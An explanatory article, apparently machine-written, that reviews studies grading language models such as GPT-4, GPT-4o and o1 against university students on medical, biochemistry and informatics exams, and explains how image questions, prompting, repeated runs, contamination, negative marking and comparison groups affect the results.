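# Language models graded against university students: exams in medicine, physiology, engineering and computer science

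## How a language model is graded alongside students

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to write answers to prompts. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a model, to the public in November 2022, and university teachers soon began giving it their own students' exams. In these studies, they enter the exam questions into the model, mark its answers on the same scale as the students' and compare the results. Most of the early exams were in medicine, and others were in physiology, engineering, computer science and law.

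### Why teachers began

Universities award degrees partly on unsupervised work, such as take-home exams and online quizzes, and assume that the student did it. In a review of 53 studies, *ChatGPT performance on multiple choice question examinations in higher education*, Newton and Xiromeriti (2024) argue that a university loses its basic legitimacy if it cannot reasonably guarantee that an assessment measures a named student's learning.

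At first nobody could tell teachers how far ChatGPT weakened that guarantee. *How might ChatGPT affect engineering education assessment methods?*, an article from the University of New South Wales in Sydney, describes how a group of engineering lecturers at seven Australian universities received many emails and invitations to information sessions at the start of 2023. The sessions offered very little information about how ChatGPT affected existing assessments, and the usual advice was to proceed with caution, so the lecturers decided to test their own courses.

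A language model can undermine an exam without being able to pass it. Newton and Xiromeriti imagine a struggling student who can answer only 40 of 200 multiple-choice questions. If the student gives the other 160 to ChatGPT and it gets 40% of them right, that adds 64 marks and raises the score from 20% to 52%. Universities also cannot rely on catching such students afterwards. Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) call detecting AI use with certainty "all but impossible" in *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, a guide for Australia's higher education regulator. They see three options: permit AI within set limits, design tasks where its use makes no difference, or supervise the student directly.

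### From exam paper to mark

The format of an exam can affect the result. Multiple-choice questions need no judgement to mark, but a candidate who guesses among five options still gets about 20%. Free-response questions, which candidates answer in their own words, calculations, code or proofs, depend less on luck but need a human marker. Newton, Summers and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT-4o Really Pass Medical Science Exams?*, point out that many early studies left out every question with an image, because the models of the time could not read images. Excluding those questions from the total tends to raise the model's percentage score.

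Leaving out questions with images can raise a model's score. In one study, GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024, correctly answered 107 of 119 sample questions (90%) for the first step of the US medical licensing exam. It got 16 of the 23 questions with images right, so leaving those out raises its score to 91 of 96 (95%). Students who sat the whole paper are graded on the image questions too. The gap can be far wider for particular kinds of picture. When the answer options were letters with arrows pointing at parts of an image, GPT-4o got 2 of 14 right, compared with 13 of 14 when the same questions offered the options in words.

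The mark also depends heavily on which model is tested. Newton and Xiromeriti found that ChatGPT running GPT-4 scored 25 percentage points higher on average than the older free versions in studies that gave both the same questions. An ordinary model starts on its answer at once, and an early slip in a long calculation tends to carry through to the end. Since late 2024, developers have also released reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which are trained to work through a long draft before they answer. In the draft, the model can try an approach, check it and drop it. This should help most with proofs and calculations, and least with questions that only require recalling a fact. Each mark applies only to one model at one date, and newer models have overtaken most of those in the published studies.

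Newton and colleagues pasted each question into a new chat with nothing added and recorded the first answer, because a cheating student would most likely do the same. This is a zero-shot prompt, which includes no worked examples or course material. More detailed prompts can raise the score. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found that GPT-4 did significantly better on the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, when the prompt included worked examples with their reasoning.

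Researchers must also decide how many times to run the model. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test scores, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several runs handles this variation fairly, but keeping only the best run inflates the score. If a model gets a question right half the time, running it three times and keeping the best answer raises the chance of a correct one to 87.5%, since the model loses the mark only if all three runs fail. A student who does not know the subject cannot pick out the right answer so reliably, so this procedure overstates the mark a student could get by cheating.

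A marker then grades the written answers, which researchers sometimes edit first. They have good reason to remove headings and bullet points, because this formatting reveals that a model wrote the answer. But if they also cut a muddled paragraph or correct a mistake, the mark partly reflects their editing.

The disguise allows blind marking, in which the markers do not know whether a student or a model wrote a script. A marker who knows may look harder for mistakes in the model's answer, or may be more easily impressed by it. Some studies avoid this problem by mixing the model's work in with students' scripts. Ding, Soldà and colleagues did this at ETH Zurich for *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025). Markers seldom notice the model's work. According to the University of Reading's *AI generated exam answers go undetected in real world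 blind test* (2024), 94% of the ChatGPT answers submitted in several undergraduate psychology modules went unnoticed, and on average they earned higher grades than the students' own.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave a mock Thai bar exam to eight models and 42 law students and practitioners who were preparing for the bar. They copied the models' essays into the same answer booklets that the human candidates used, replaced names with numbers and shuffled the booklets. They never told the examiners that any candidate was a machine.

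Blind grading removes a bias, but markers can still disagree. Three examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 out of 10 to an essay that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code.

Finally, the students themselves can bias the comparison. The Thai candidates wrote by hand, under supervision and without aids, but they were sitting a mock exam. Students may revise less when a mark doesn't count, which would make the model look better. Take-home exams can bias the comparison against the model, because some students may use ChatGPT and get higher marks. Martínez adds that a closed-book exam is closed only for the humans, since a model retains much of the text it was trained on.

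### Pass mark, class average and percentile rank

There are three common ways to judge a model's exam score, and they can give three different impressions of the same score. Suppose ten students score 42, 48, 55, 61, 66, 70, 74, 79, 85 and 90 out of 100 in an exam with a pass mark of 50, and a model scores 58.

- Against the pass mark, the model passes with 8 points to spare.
- Against the class average of 67, it falls short by 9 points.
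- Its percentile rank, the share of the comparison group that scored below it, is 30, because it beat three students of the ten.

A language model can pass an exam and still score lower than most of the students who took it.

Newton and Xiromeriti found the same gap between passing and outperforming students in their review of real exams. GPT-4 reached the pass mark in 26 of the 28 exams that had one, but beat the average student in only 7 of 20. Where the pass mark is low and the students are strong, as in medical licensing, a model can pass comfortably and still do poorly compared with them.

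Percentile rank depends on who is in the comparison group. If the two failing students are dropped from the invented class, the model beats one student of eight and its rank falls from 30 to about 13, though its answers haven't changed. The comparison group also affects GPT-4's rank on the Uniform Bar Exam, which much of the United States uses. OpenAI reported that the model scored around the top 10%. Martínez found that this figure fits a score chart from a February sitting in Illinois, and most people who sit in February have already failed in July. The same score ranks near the 68th percentile among July candidates, near the 62nd among people sitting for the first time, and between the 45th and 48th among those who passed.

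### Why the length of the exam matters

An exam is a sample. A medical school could ask thousands of reasonable questions about the heart and picks a few, so a model's score is an estimate of its true rate, the share it would get right on an endless supply of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic. For questions that are simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score is

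√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the proportion correct and n the number of questions. About 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score give a 95% interval. For a model that gets 85% on 937 questions, the standard error is about 1.2 points, and the true rate probably lies within 2.3 points of 85%.

Short exams are much less informative. For a model that gets 18 out of 20, or 90%, the formula gives a range from 77% to 103%. The upper limit is impossible because the formula is unreliable when there are few questions and the score is close to 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that includes only the true rates under which 18 out of 20 would be unsurprising, runs from about 70% to 97%. If the class averaged 80%, those 20 questions would not be enough to conclude that the model knows the subject better than the class does. The class might do better than the model on a different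 exam.

The standard error of a model's score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. Running the model several times on each question also reduces the error, but only up to a point. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, Miller shows that four runs per question halve the variance and that no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Related questions also add less information than separate ones, as when five questions concern the same patient. On one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

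The choice of questions affects essay exam scores most, because these exams have so few questions. In the Thai study, Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 0, 7 and 4 out of 10 on its three essays. With a different first question, its total of 11 out of 30 could easily have been a pass.

### Questions the model has met before

Training-data contamination occurs when the text a model learned from includes exam questions or their answers. It can raise the model's score, as a leaked paper can raise a student's. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens. Crawlers may collect the test itself, or blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that contain the problem. Developers may also include similar questions and answers in later rounds of training, occasionally on purpose. Paraphrases and translations count as contamination too, so a search for exact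 copies can miss it.

Seeing test questions in training inflates a model's mark by widely varying amounts. In one experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), mixing the questions of six tests into the training of a small open model raised its average from 42% to 53%. Lighter exposure may have no visible effect at first. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found no consistent gain from including five copies of a test in the main body of training text, but after later training for particular tasks, a gap of more than 2% appeared in almost every case. Models also differ in how much of a test they can reproduce. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reported that the recent model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could reproduce 96% of the problems in a well-known programming test together with their reference solutions,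 while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base could reproduce 9%.

Exam studies have mostly ignored the risk that a model has already seen the questions. Newton and Xiromeriti found that only 28 of 114 analyses reported any step against it. The older ChatGPT averaged 56% in those analyses and 51% in the rest, but the exams were different, so the comparison is weak. In a better test, Newton and colleagues rewrote 100 published UK medical licensing questions three times, changing the patients, wording and answer options but keeping the medical content. GPT-4o scored 93%, 91% and 95% on the rewrites, about the same as on the originals, and answered 60 of 62 entirely new questions correctly. Recall of particular questions cannot explain much of this performance, but medical knowledge can, and students also learn facts from textbooks.

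Newton and colleagues consider it irrelevant to a teacher worried about cheating whether a model's right answers come from knowledge or memorization, since the student gets the marks either way. The difference matters for predicting a model's score on next year's exam from last year's, or for comparing its ability with the students'. A high score on a public question bank, such as the past questions of the German medical licensing exam, could come from either source, and the score alone cannot show which. A model cannot have memorized the answers to an exam written after its training ended. Questions that examiners have kept private can also rule out memorization. The Thai examiners wrote theirs before the study collected any answers, and none of the questions was online.

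Newly written exam questions still cover familiar content, because examiners return to the same core topics, and a model trained on hundreds of similar problems is likely to do well on them. Once somebody posts a new exam, later models may also train on it. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) therefore keeps replacing its test material with newly published text, and a teacher who wants to repeat a comparison with a later model also needs new questions.

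## German medical licensing questions

Germany's medical licensing exam is convenient for comparing models with students because the questions, answers and students' results are all public. Medical students sit two written state exams: M1, after the second year, covers preclinical subjects such as anatomy and physiology, and M2, after the fifth year, covers clinical medicine. Each has 320 questions with five options and one right answer, and the pass mark is 60%. M2 takes five hours a day for three days. A national institute, the Institut für medizinische und pharmazeutische Prüfungsfragen (IMPP), sets both exams, which take place nationwide twice a year.

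After each sitting, the IMPP removes faulty questions and publishes the national results. Researchers usually copy past questions from commercial study platforms such as AMBOSS. They can compare models with the national results instead of recruiting students, and they can check each answer against an official key. The exam also suits language models because, according to *Performance of Large Language Models on Cognitive Aptitude Testing* (2026), licensing exams like M2 mainly test whether candidates can retrieve and apply knowledge they already have. Because the questions are public, models may have been trained on them, a problem known as contamination.

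### GPT-4 at three sittings

*Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* (Meyer, Riese and Streichert, 2024) tested both models on the M2 exams of October 2021, April 2022 and October 2022, 937 questions in all. The researchers chose these exams to avoid contamination, since the models' training data ended in about September 2021. They entered the questions in German on ChatGPT's website in early 2023. If the model chose no option or more than one, they asked again, up to four times.

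GPT-4 answered 796 questions (85%) correctly, while the students averaged 76%. GPT-3.5 answered 548 (58%) correctly and passed only the April 2022 exam. GPT-4's percentile rank was 92.8 in October 2021, 99.5 in April 2022 and 92.6 in October 2022. GPT-3.5's percentile rank was 8.6.

These ranks may slightly overstate the models' performance, because Meyer, Riese and Streichert chart them beside scores that leave out the questions with images, which the students had to answer. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, Roos, Kasapovic and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on the two 2022 sittings and counted all 630 valid questions. GPT-4 got 88.1% right and the students averaged 74.6%. In the autumn, GPT-4 scored 263 out of 311. The students averaged 230.7 with a standard deviation of 22.6, so GPT-4 was 1.43 standard deviations above the average, or at about the 92nd percentile on a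 bell curve. In the spring, GPT-4 scored 292 out of 319, and only 0.5% of candidates scored between 291 and 300. Both results agree with the ranks from Meyer, Riese and Streichert.

The two studies share most of their questions, so the second adds little evidence about how GPT-4 would do on a different exam. They do show that the result holds with a different research team and procedure. Roos and colleagues sent their questions through OpenAI's programming interface, with an opening line that introduced them as multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge. The students' marks were close together, which explains how a lead of about ten percentage points can put a model ahead of more than 90% of students.

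GPT-4 did just as well on later exams. In *The Performance of Artificial Intelligence on a National Medical Licensing Examination*, a letter in *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*, Geissler, Goeben and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro on the M1 and M2 exams of autumn 2023. They ran the test that December and left out every question with an illustration. GPT-4 scored 93.1% on M1 and 94% on M2, GPT-3.5 scored 77.1% and 76.4%, and Gemini Pro scored 74.8% and 65.5%. All three models passed both exams.

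The students' scores, unlike the models', include the illustrated questions, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The students averaged 230 right answers on M1 and 233 on M2. GPT-4 got 244 and 251 from the text questions alone, so it beat the average student even with no marks for the rest. GPT-3.5 got a higher percentage of the text questions right than the students got of all valid questions (about 74%), but this came to only 202 and 204 right answers. To match the average student, it would have needed 28 of the 51 illustrated questions on M1 and 29 of the 48 on M2.

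### Questions with pictures

Language models can answer many picture questions without seeing the picture. The counts that Roos and colleagues give with and without these questions imply that GPT-4 got 40 of 60 right from the text alone and GPT-3.5 got 25, while guessing would yield about 12. Meyer, Riese and Streichert excluded only questions they judged impossible to answer from the text, roughly a hundred, and GPT-4 still got about two thirds of them right. The written case history often narrows the options enough for a good guess. In both studies, leaving out the picture questions raises GPT-4's score by only two or three points.

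If GPT-3.5 had answered the autumn 2023 picture questions correctly at the same rate, it would have gained about 20 marks on each paper and scored a little below the average student on both.

*Evaluating Bard Gemini Pro and GPT-4 Vision Against Student Performance* (Roos, Martin and Kaczmarczyk, 2024) tested two of the first models that accept images on 1,070 AMBOSS questions with one image each, 605 in English and 465 in German. GPT-4 Vision got 56.9% right, and Gemini Pro, accessed through Google's chatbot Bard, got 44.6%. GPT-4 Vision gave no answer to 172 questions and scored 67.8% on the rest.

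The study reports two student figures alongside these scores, 63% and 94.5%, both based on AMBOSS's record of what share of its users chose each option. Neither is an average student's mark. The 63% is the proportion of questions that more than 60% of users got right. If 61% of users got each question right, this figure would be 100%, and if 59% did, it would be zero, though the average user's score would differ by only two percentage points. The 94.5% is the proportion of questions where the right answer was the most popular one. Even a question that only a quarter of users got right can count as correct, if the other users were split among the wrong options. This is the score a class would get by voting on every question, which is much higher than its typical member's score.

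The data cannot show whether GPT-4 Vision did better or worse than the average AMBOSS user. Roos, Martin and Kaczmarczyk point out that it scores above the users' average of 63% if its unanswered questions are excluded. But the two scores then cover different sets of questions, because the 63% is based on all 1,070, and a blank answer would earn nothing in an exam.

The German and English results are also hard to compare because the questions were different. Both models did better on the German questions, which surprised the researchers, who had expected them to do better in English. Of the questions it answered, GPT-4 Vision got 82.9% right in German and 58.6% in English. Students also scored higher in German, with 75.1% against 53.7%, so the German questions were probably easier. GPT-4 Vision also left 27% of the German questions unanswered, but only 8% of the English ones.

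The researchers also did not test the same questions with the images removed, so it is unknown how many of GPT-4 Vision's correct answers came from the images and how many came from the text, as in the earlier studies.

### Why GPT-3.5's score varies

GPT-3.5 fails the exam in one study and passes it comfortably in another.

| Study | Papers | How they reached GPT-3.5 | All questions | Without image questions |
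|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer, Riese and Streichert | M2, October 2021 to October 2022 | ChatGPT website, January 2023 version | 58% | 61% |
| Roos and colleagues | M2, spring and autumn 2022 | Programming interface, June 2023 | 66% | 68% |
| Geissler and colleagues | M1, autumn 2023 | ChatGPT website, December 2023 | – | 77% |
| Geissler and colleagues | M2, autumn 2023 | ChatGPT website, December 2023 | – | 76% |

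Part of the explanation is how the studies treat image questions. In the study by Meyer, Riese and Streichert, leaving them out raises GPT-3.5's scores by about three points, enough to turn two fails into passes, at 60.22% and 60.07%. *ChatGPT Passes German State Examination in Medicine With Picture Questions Omitted* (Jung, Gudera and colleagues, 2023), the first study to try ChatGPT on these exams, also excluded them.

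Image questions cannot explain the rest of the difference between studies. The two studies that counted every question both include the spring 2022 exam, with the same 319 valid questions, but GPT-3.5 got 195 right in one and 219 in the other. Chance plays a role in this 24-mark gap, but probably a small one. Meyer, Riese and Streichert cite research in which GPT-3.5 answered 15% of medical questions inconsistently, which would be about 48 questions on this exam. Some answers would change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, so the total would typically move by seven marks or fewer.

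The remaining possible explanations are the model version and the prompt. OpenAI kept the name GPT-3.5 through several updates, and the two studies used versions about five months apart. They also worded their prompts differently. Because both differed, the studies cannot show which mattered more.

The later rise to 76% on M2 does not seem to be due to an easier exam. Students averaged about 74% on the autumn 2023 exam, much the same as in 2022, though an exam can be equally hard for students and easier for a model. In *ChatGPT for use in technology-enhanced learning in anesthesiology and emergency medicine*, ChatGPT scored 71.1% on the text questions in a set of 1,025, compared with 66.7% in the study by Jung and colleagues. The two studies differed much more on single subjects. In ophthalmology, ChatGPT scored 85.7% in one and 55.6% in the other, on a handful of questions each. Claims that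 a model is strong in one specialty and weak in another often rest on samples of this size.

A GPT-3.5 score on the German exam is therefore hard to interpret without the date, the exam paper and the rule for images. GPT-4's scores vary less. It got 91% on the spring 2022 exam paper in both studies.

### Anatomy questions and an unpublished set

Kipp (2024), in *From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.o*, tested language models only on anatomy, using questions from the M1 exam. All three parts of the study exclude questions with images.

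Between February and May 2023, Kipp twice gave GPT-3.5 the gross anatomy questions from two exams. On the autumn 2022 exam it got 27 of 45 right (60%), and 29 (64%) when Kipp repeated the questions the next day. On the spring 2021 exam it got 25 of 47 (53%) and then 27 (57%). Kipp's abstract gives 60–64% for both exams, which overstates the 2021 result. When Kipp asked "Are you sure?" about the answers that were still wrong, GPT-3.5 corrected only four. It mostly kept its answer, and sometimes apologised and gave another wrong one.

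In June 2024 Kipp put the same questions to GPT-4o. It got 42 of 45 right on the autumn 2022 paper (93%) and all 47 on the spring 2021 paper.

The last part compares GPT-4o with students on 344 questions from six exams, spring 2021 to autumn 2023, and adds embryology and microscopic anatomy. GPT-4o averaged 95.54% and the students 72.15%, and it outscored them on every exam.

All six papers were online by the time of these tests, and the version of GPT-4o that Kipp used could search the web, so it might have looked up the answers or been trained on them. To rule this out, Kipp gave it 30 randomly chosen questions from past anatomy exams at Rostock's medical school. Kipp reasoned that these questions, written by the school's lecturers, would not be in any online collection. GPT-4o got 29 right, about the same share as on the state exams.

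This check is good evidence that GPT-4o did not mostly remember or look up the state exam answers. If its true rate had been 72%, the same as the students', it would have got 29 or more out of 30 less than once in a thousand tries. But the Wilson interval for 29 out of 30 runs from about 83% to 99%, so the check would probably not reveal it if GPT-4o's marks on the published papers were ten points too high.

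The two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty. Kipp reports no student marks for the Rostock questions, and if they are easier than the national ones, a model that lost a few points on unseen material could still get 29 right. Students at many universities share old exam questions, so it is an assumption that the Rostock questions were not online. The check also covers only the exact questions, and GPT-4o could have searched for the anatomical fact behind an unpublished question, which a student in the exam hall cannot do.

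Other results reduce both worries. Roos and colleagues also tested Bing, Microsoft's chatbot, which used GPT-4 technology and searched the web. It scored 86.0%, slightly below GPT-4 without a web connection, although the answers to the 2022 papers were public by then. In the study by Meyer, Riese and Streichert, GPT-4 scored 85% on papers that its training text should not have contained. Kipp's GPT-3.5 results also show no sign of memorised questions. The model did slightly worse on the spring 2021 paper, which predates the end of its training text, than on the autumn 2022 paper, which came later. GPT-4o also answered rewritten British questions as well as the originals. Together, these results suggest that contamination may add a few points to a model's mark but does not explain its lead over the students.

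### Students in and out of exam season

Candidates spend months preparing for the state exams, so the national results measure them when they know the material best. A doctor or a student in the middle of term has forgotten some of it. A model's score does not decline in this way, so its lead over the same people might be larger if they took the exam at another time.

Leufkens, Pons-Kühnemann and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative analysis between the performance of ChatGPT and medical students*, compared the two at the University of Giessen. In April 2025 they gave 143 medical students ten questions from the M1 exam held about 26 weeks earlier, which most of the students had passed. They chose clinically relevant questions of moderate difficulty and left out chemistry and mathematics.

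The students averaged 6.77 out of 10. ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller GPT-4 model each scored 9. All three missed the same question, about why high blood pressure can increase urine production. They answered that the kidney's outer layer filters more blood. The correct answer was that more blood flows through the inner layer, the renal medulla. The models' answer was also the most common among the students, 35% of whom got the question right.

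The Giessen students scored 67.7% on these ten questions half a year after the exam, in which the national average was 66.8%. These scores do not show a decline, although Leufkens and colleagues suggest that forgetting probably lowered the students' marks, and cite a study in which physiology scores fell from 70.4% to 53.5% over a similar period. The models led the exam candidates by about 23 points and the Giessen students, who were not preparing for an exam, by about 22. If the students had forgotten as much as those in the physiology study, the lead would have been about 40 points.

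Preparation may still make a difference despite this result. The Giessen students had already seen these questions in the exam, and many students look up the answers afterwards, which would hide some forgetting. They may also have been stronger than the national average, and the study has no exam marks for the same people. Ten questions are also too few to measure the models' accuracy precisely. A score of nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 98%, and GPT-3.5 did much better here than on whole papers, so the selection probably suited it.

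In the German data at least, the makeup of the comparison group matters far more than when the group takes the test. *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash* (Meyer, Karay and colleagues, 2025) uses the Progress Test Medicine, a 200-question test that about 12,000 students at 19 universities in Germany, Austria and Switzerland take throughout their studies. The questions are at the level of a graduating doctor. In February and March 2025, DeepSeek-R1 got 96% right, Gemini 2.0 Flash 94% and o3-mini 92.5%. The students averaged 35%.

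Most of the difference between this lead of about 60 points and GPT-4's lead of 9 to 14 points on M2 comes from the students, although the models had also improved. The 35% includes first-year students who have not yet studied most of the subjects in the test, while everyone in the M2 results has finished five years of medical school. The score of 96% is only two points above GPT-4's 94% on the text questions of autumn 2023. Comparing the lead with the one on M2 would require the marks of final-year students alone.

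## Medical school course exams, from multiple choice to written answers

A national licensing exam has thousands of candidates, and its past questions are often public. A few lecturers write a course exam for one class, usually keep the questions private and choose their own marking rules. The questions are therefore less likely to be in a model's training data. But each result depends on a single class, which may have fewer than ten students.

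### Four Spanish exams with negative marking

In *When AI models take the exam*, Ros-Arlanzón, Gutarra-Ávila and colleagues (2025) tested five models on the final exams of four clinical courses at Miguel Hernández University in Spain. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, DeepSeek R1, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The courses' lecturers wrote the exams in Spanish, and each question had four options and one right answer. One researcher entered the questions by hand in early 2025, set no time limit and repeated each exam one to seven days later.

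The comparison group is 442 exam scores from third- and fourth-year students, who took the exams for credit under normal conditions. A student who took more than one of the courses may be counted more than once. Spanish universities mark out of 10, and the usual pass mark is 5. The models' course averages ranged from 7.46 to 9.88, and the students' from 4.28 to 7.32.

| Course | Penalty per wrong answer | Students' mean | Best student | Lowest model | Highest model |
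|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | 0.25 | 4.28 | 7.85 | 8.75 (Gemini) | 9.88 (o1) |
| Respiratory medicine | 0.25 | 5.78 | 8.70 | 7.46 (GPT-4o) | 9.04 (o1) |
| Neurology | 0.33 | 7.32 | 9.73 | 8.80 (Gemini) | 9.87 (o1) |
| Cardiovascular medicine | 0.33 | 5.28 | 8.15 | 8.09 (GPT-4o) | 9.11 (Copilot, no images) |

Every model outscored the average student in all four courses, and o1 outscored the best student in each. In infectious diseases, where the average student failed, every model outscored the best student.

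The ranking of the models is less certain. Copilot and Gemini could not take the image questions in the cardiovascular exam, so the researchers left those questions out for them. These two models got the two highest marks, possibly because their version of the exam was easier. In infectious diseases, no two models differed by more than chance could explain.

Ros-Arlanzón and colleagues measured agreement between the two runs with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement. It equals 1 when the runs agree on every question and is close to 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Values ranged from 0.79, for DeepSeek R1 in respiratory medicine, to 1.00, so a single run would have given much the same marks. High agreement does not show that the answers were correct, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

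### What the penalty does to the comparison

Under negative marking, a wrong answer costs marks and a blank costs nothing. The Spanish exams used this formula, where R is the penalty:

score = (right − R × wrong) × 10 / total questions

Suppose two candidates sit a 50-question paper with a penalty of 0.33. Both know 30 answers and are unsure of the other 20.

- The first leaves the 20 blank and scores 30 × 10/50 = 6.00.
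- The second answers everything. Blind guessing gets about 5 of the 20 right and 15 wrong, for a score of (35 − 4.95) × 10/50 = 6.01.
- If the second candidate can rule out two options each time, about 10 of the 20 will be right. The score is then (40 − 3.3) × 10/50 = 7.34.

The penalty of 0.33 cancels the gain from blind guessing almost exactly, so any partial knowledge makes it worth answering. With a penalty of 0.25, even blind guessing raises the expected score, and the second candidate would average 6.25. Answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds R/(1 + R), where R is the penalty. This threshold is 20% for a penalty of 0.25 and 24.8% for 0.33. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance, so a candidate who wants the highest expected score should never leave a blank on these papers. But if only 2 of the 20 guesses are right, the score with the 0.33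 penalty falls to 5.21, so a student close to the pass mark may prefer not to guess.

The prompt told the models about the penalty and invited them to omit answers when unsure, but they all answered every question. Answering every question was the best tactic under these rules, so it is not evidence of overconfidence, and it does not show whether the models can identify which of their answers are likely to be wrong. A penalty of a full mark would test that ability, because answering would then raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

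The students' scores do not separate blanks from wrong answers, so part of the models' lead may come from exam tactics, though probably less than half. In the example, informed guessing on 20 of the 50 questions scored 1.34 points more than leaving them blank, while the models' average lead across the courses was about 3 points.

Negative marking also widens the gaps between candidates. GPT-4o's score of 7.46 in respiratory medicine corresponds to about 80% correct answers. A student who answered every question and scored the class average of 5.78 would have got about 66% right. The gap is 17 points out of 100 on the exam's scale but 14 points in the percentage of correct answers. A 14-point gap is at the top of GPT-4's range on the German M2 exam.

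### Other classes, other results

In *Large Language Models in Biochemistry Education* (2025), Bolgova, Shypilova and Mavrych drew 200 questions at random from the exam database of a medical biochemistry course, leaving out those with images or tables. Students had averaged 72.8% on these questions. In August 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.5%, GPT-4 85.1% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 78.5%, while Copilot scored below the students, at 64%.

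Bolgova and colleagues report that the four chatbots averaged 81.1%, or 8.3 points above the class, but the four scores they give average 80.0%. The chatbots' average means little anyway, because a student who cheats uses one chatbot. Claude would have put that student about 20 points above the class average, and Copilot about 9 points below it. Gemini beat the class by 5.7 points, which is also its margin of error on 200 questions, so it might not beat the class on another set.

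Each chatbot answered the 200 questions five times. Claude, Gemini and Copilot gave identical answers each time, while GPT-4's score varied from 84% to 86.5%. The researchers pasted in 50 questions at a time, or only a few for Copilot, and repeated them without a pause. If they stayed in the same conversation, a chatbot could have copied its earlier answers, so the identical results are weak evidence of consistency. The Spanish team avoided this by opening a new session for each question wherever the platform allowed it.

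Hersh and Fultz Hollis (2024), in *Results and implications for generative AI*, compared six models with 139 students on their own online course at Oregon Health & Science University. The course introduces biomedical and health informatics, which is the use of data and computing in health care. The students were 30 graduate students, 85 professionals in continuing education and 24 medical students. All took ten quizzes of ten multiple-choice questions, and 51 also took a final exam of 33 questions, each answered in a sentence or less.

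Hersh and Fultz Hollis conclude that all six models scored between the 50th and 75th percentiles of the students. This is true of the quizzes, where the models averaged 81% to 88%. The students' median was 81% and their 75th percentile 90%. The final exam spread the models much further apart:

| Model | Quizzes | Final exam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 85% | 91% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 81% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 88% |
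| Copilot | 88% | 85% |
| Mistral-Large | 83% | 82% |
| ChatGPT Plus (GPT-4) | 88% | 76% |
| Students' 25th percentile | 73% | 76% |
| Students' median | 81% | 85% |
| Students' 75th percentile | 90% | 89.5% |

Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Opus did better on the final than three quarters of the students who sat it, while ChatGPT Plus reached only the 25th percentile. Hersh and Fultz Hollis add the two marks together, which puts ChatGPT Plus and Mistral-Large one or two points below 166 out of 200, the sum of the students' two medians. The models' positions on the combined mark are only approximate, because the sum of two medians is generally not the median of the totals, and these two medians come from different groups of students.

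The students took the course between spring 2023 and early 2024, unsupervised and with internet access. Hersh and Fultz Hollis acknowledge that some students may have used AI. The two teachers also marked the models' final exams knowing where they came from, though one-sentence factual answers leave less room for bias than essays do.

A model's lead over students can also change because the students' marks change. *Impact of Prompt Engineering on the Performance of ChatGPT Variants* compared several OpenAI models with 143 fourth-year medical students on the same midterm and final. The students averaged 89.4% on the midterm and 80.2% on the final, while o1 scored 94.1% and 92.4%. Its lead grew from 5 points to 12 because the students' average fell much more than its own score. GPT-3.5 scored about 30 points below the students on the midterm and about 25 below them on the final.

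A second prompt can raise a model's rank in a class considerably. A 2026 study, which shares the main title *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* with the German study by Roos and colleagues, gave ChatGPT a 49-question exam and compared the results with those of a class of 41. On the first prompt, which is the fairer comparison with the students, GPT-3.5 got 28 right, slightly below the class average of 29.5, and GPT-4 got 43, level with the best student. After a second prompt, GPT-3.5 got 40, which would have placed it fourth, and GPT-4 got 46.

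### Written answers under blind marking

A candidate can recognise the right option in a multiple-choice question but has to produce a written answer.

Stribling, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *The model student*, gave GPT-4 nine exams from graduate biomedical courses at the University of Florida in spring 2023. The subjects included virology, genetics, cancer epidemiology, biostatistics and ethics. Most questions called for answers of a quarter to half a page. The researchers copied GPT-4's answers into the exam form without editing them, and the lecturers marked seven of the nine exams blind, alongside the students' answers. The marking was partly blind for the virology exam and not blind for the bacterial genetics exam.

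GPT-4 produced up to three sets of answers per exam: one from a bare prompt, one from a prompt that told it to act as an expert, and a shortened version of the expert answers. At least one set matched or beat the class average on seven of the nine exams, and on four exams at least one set beat every student. GPT-4's average lead over all the exams was only 0.3 to 3.2 percentage points, depending on the prompt, and could easily be due to chance. The average conceals large differences between the exams:

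- On the seven exams without figures, GPT-4 averaged 7.8 points above the students.
- In advanced virology, where seven of the 13 questions used figures, it scored 91.0% and the students 91.1%.
- In advanced genetics, which relied heavily on figures and drawings, it scored 41.6% with the bare prompt and 44.6% with the expert prompt. The students averaged 79.3%.

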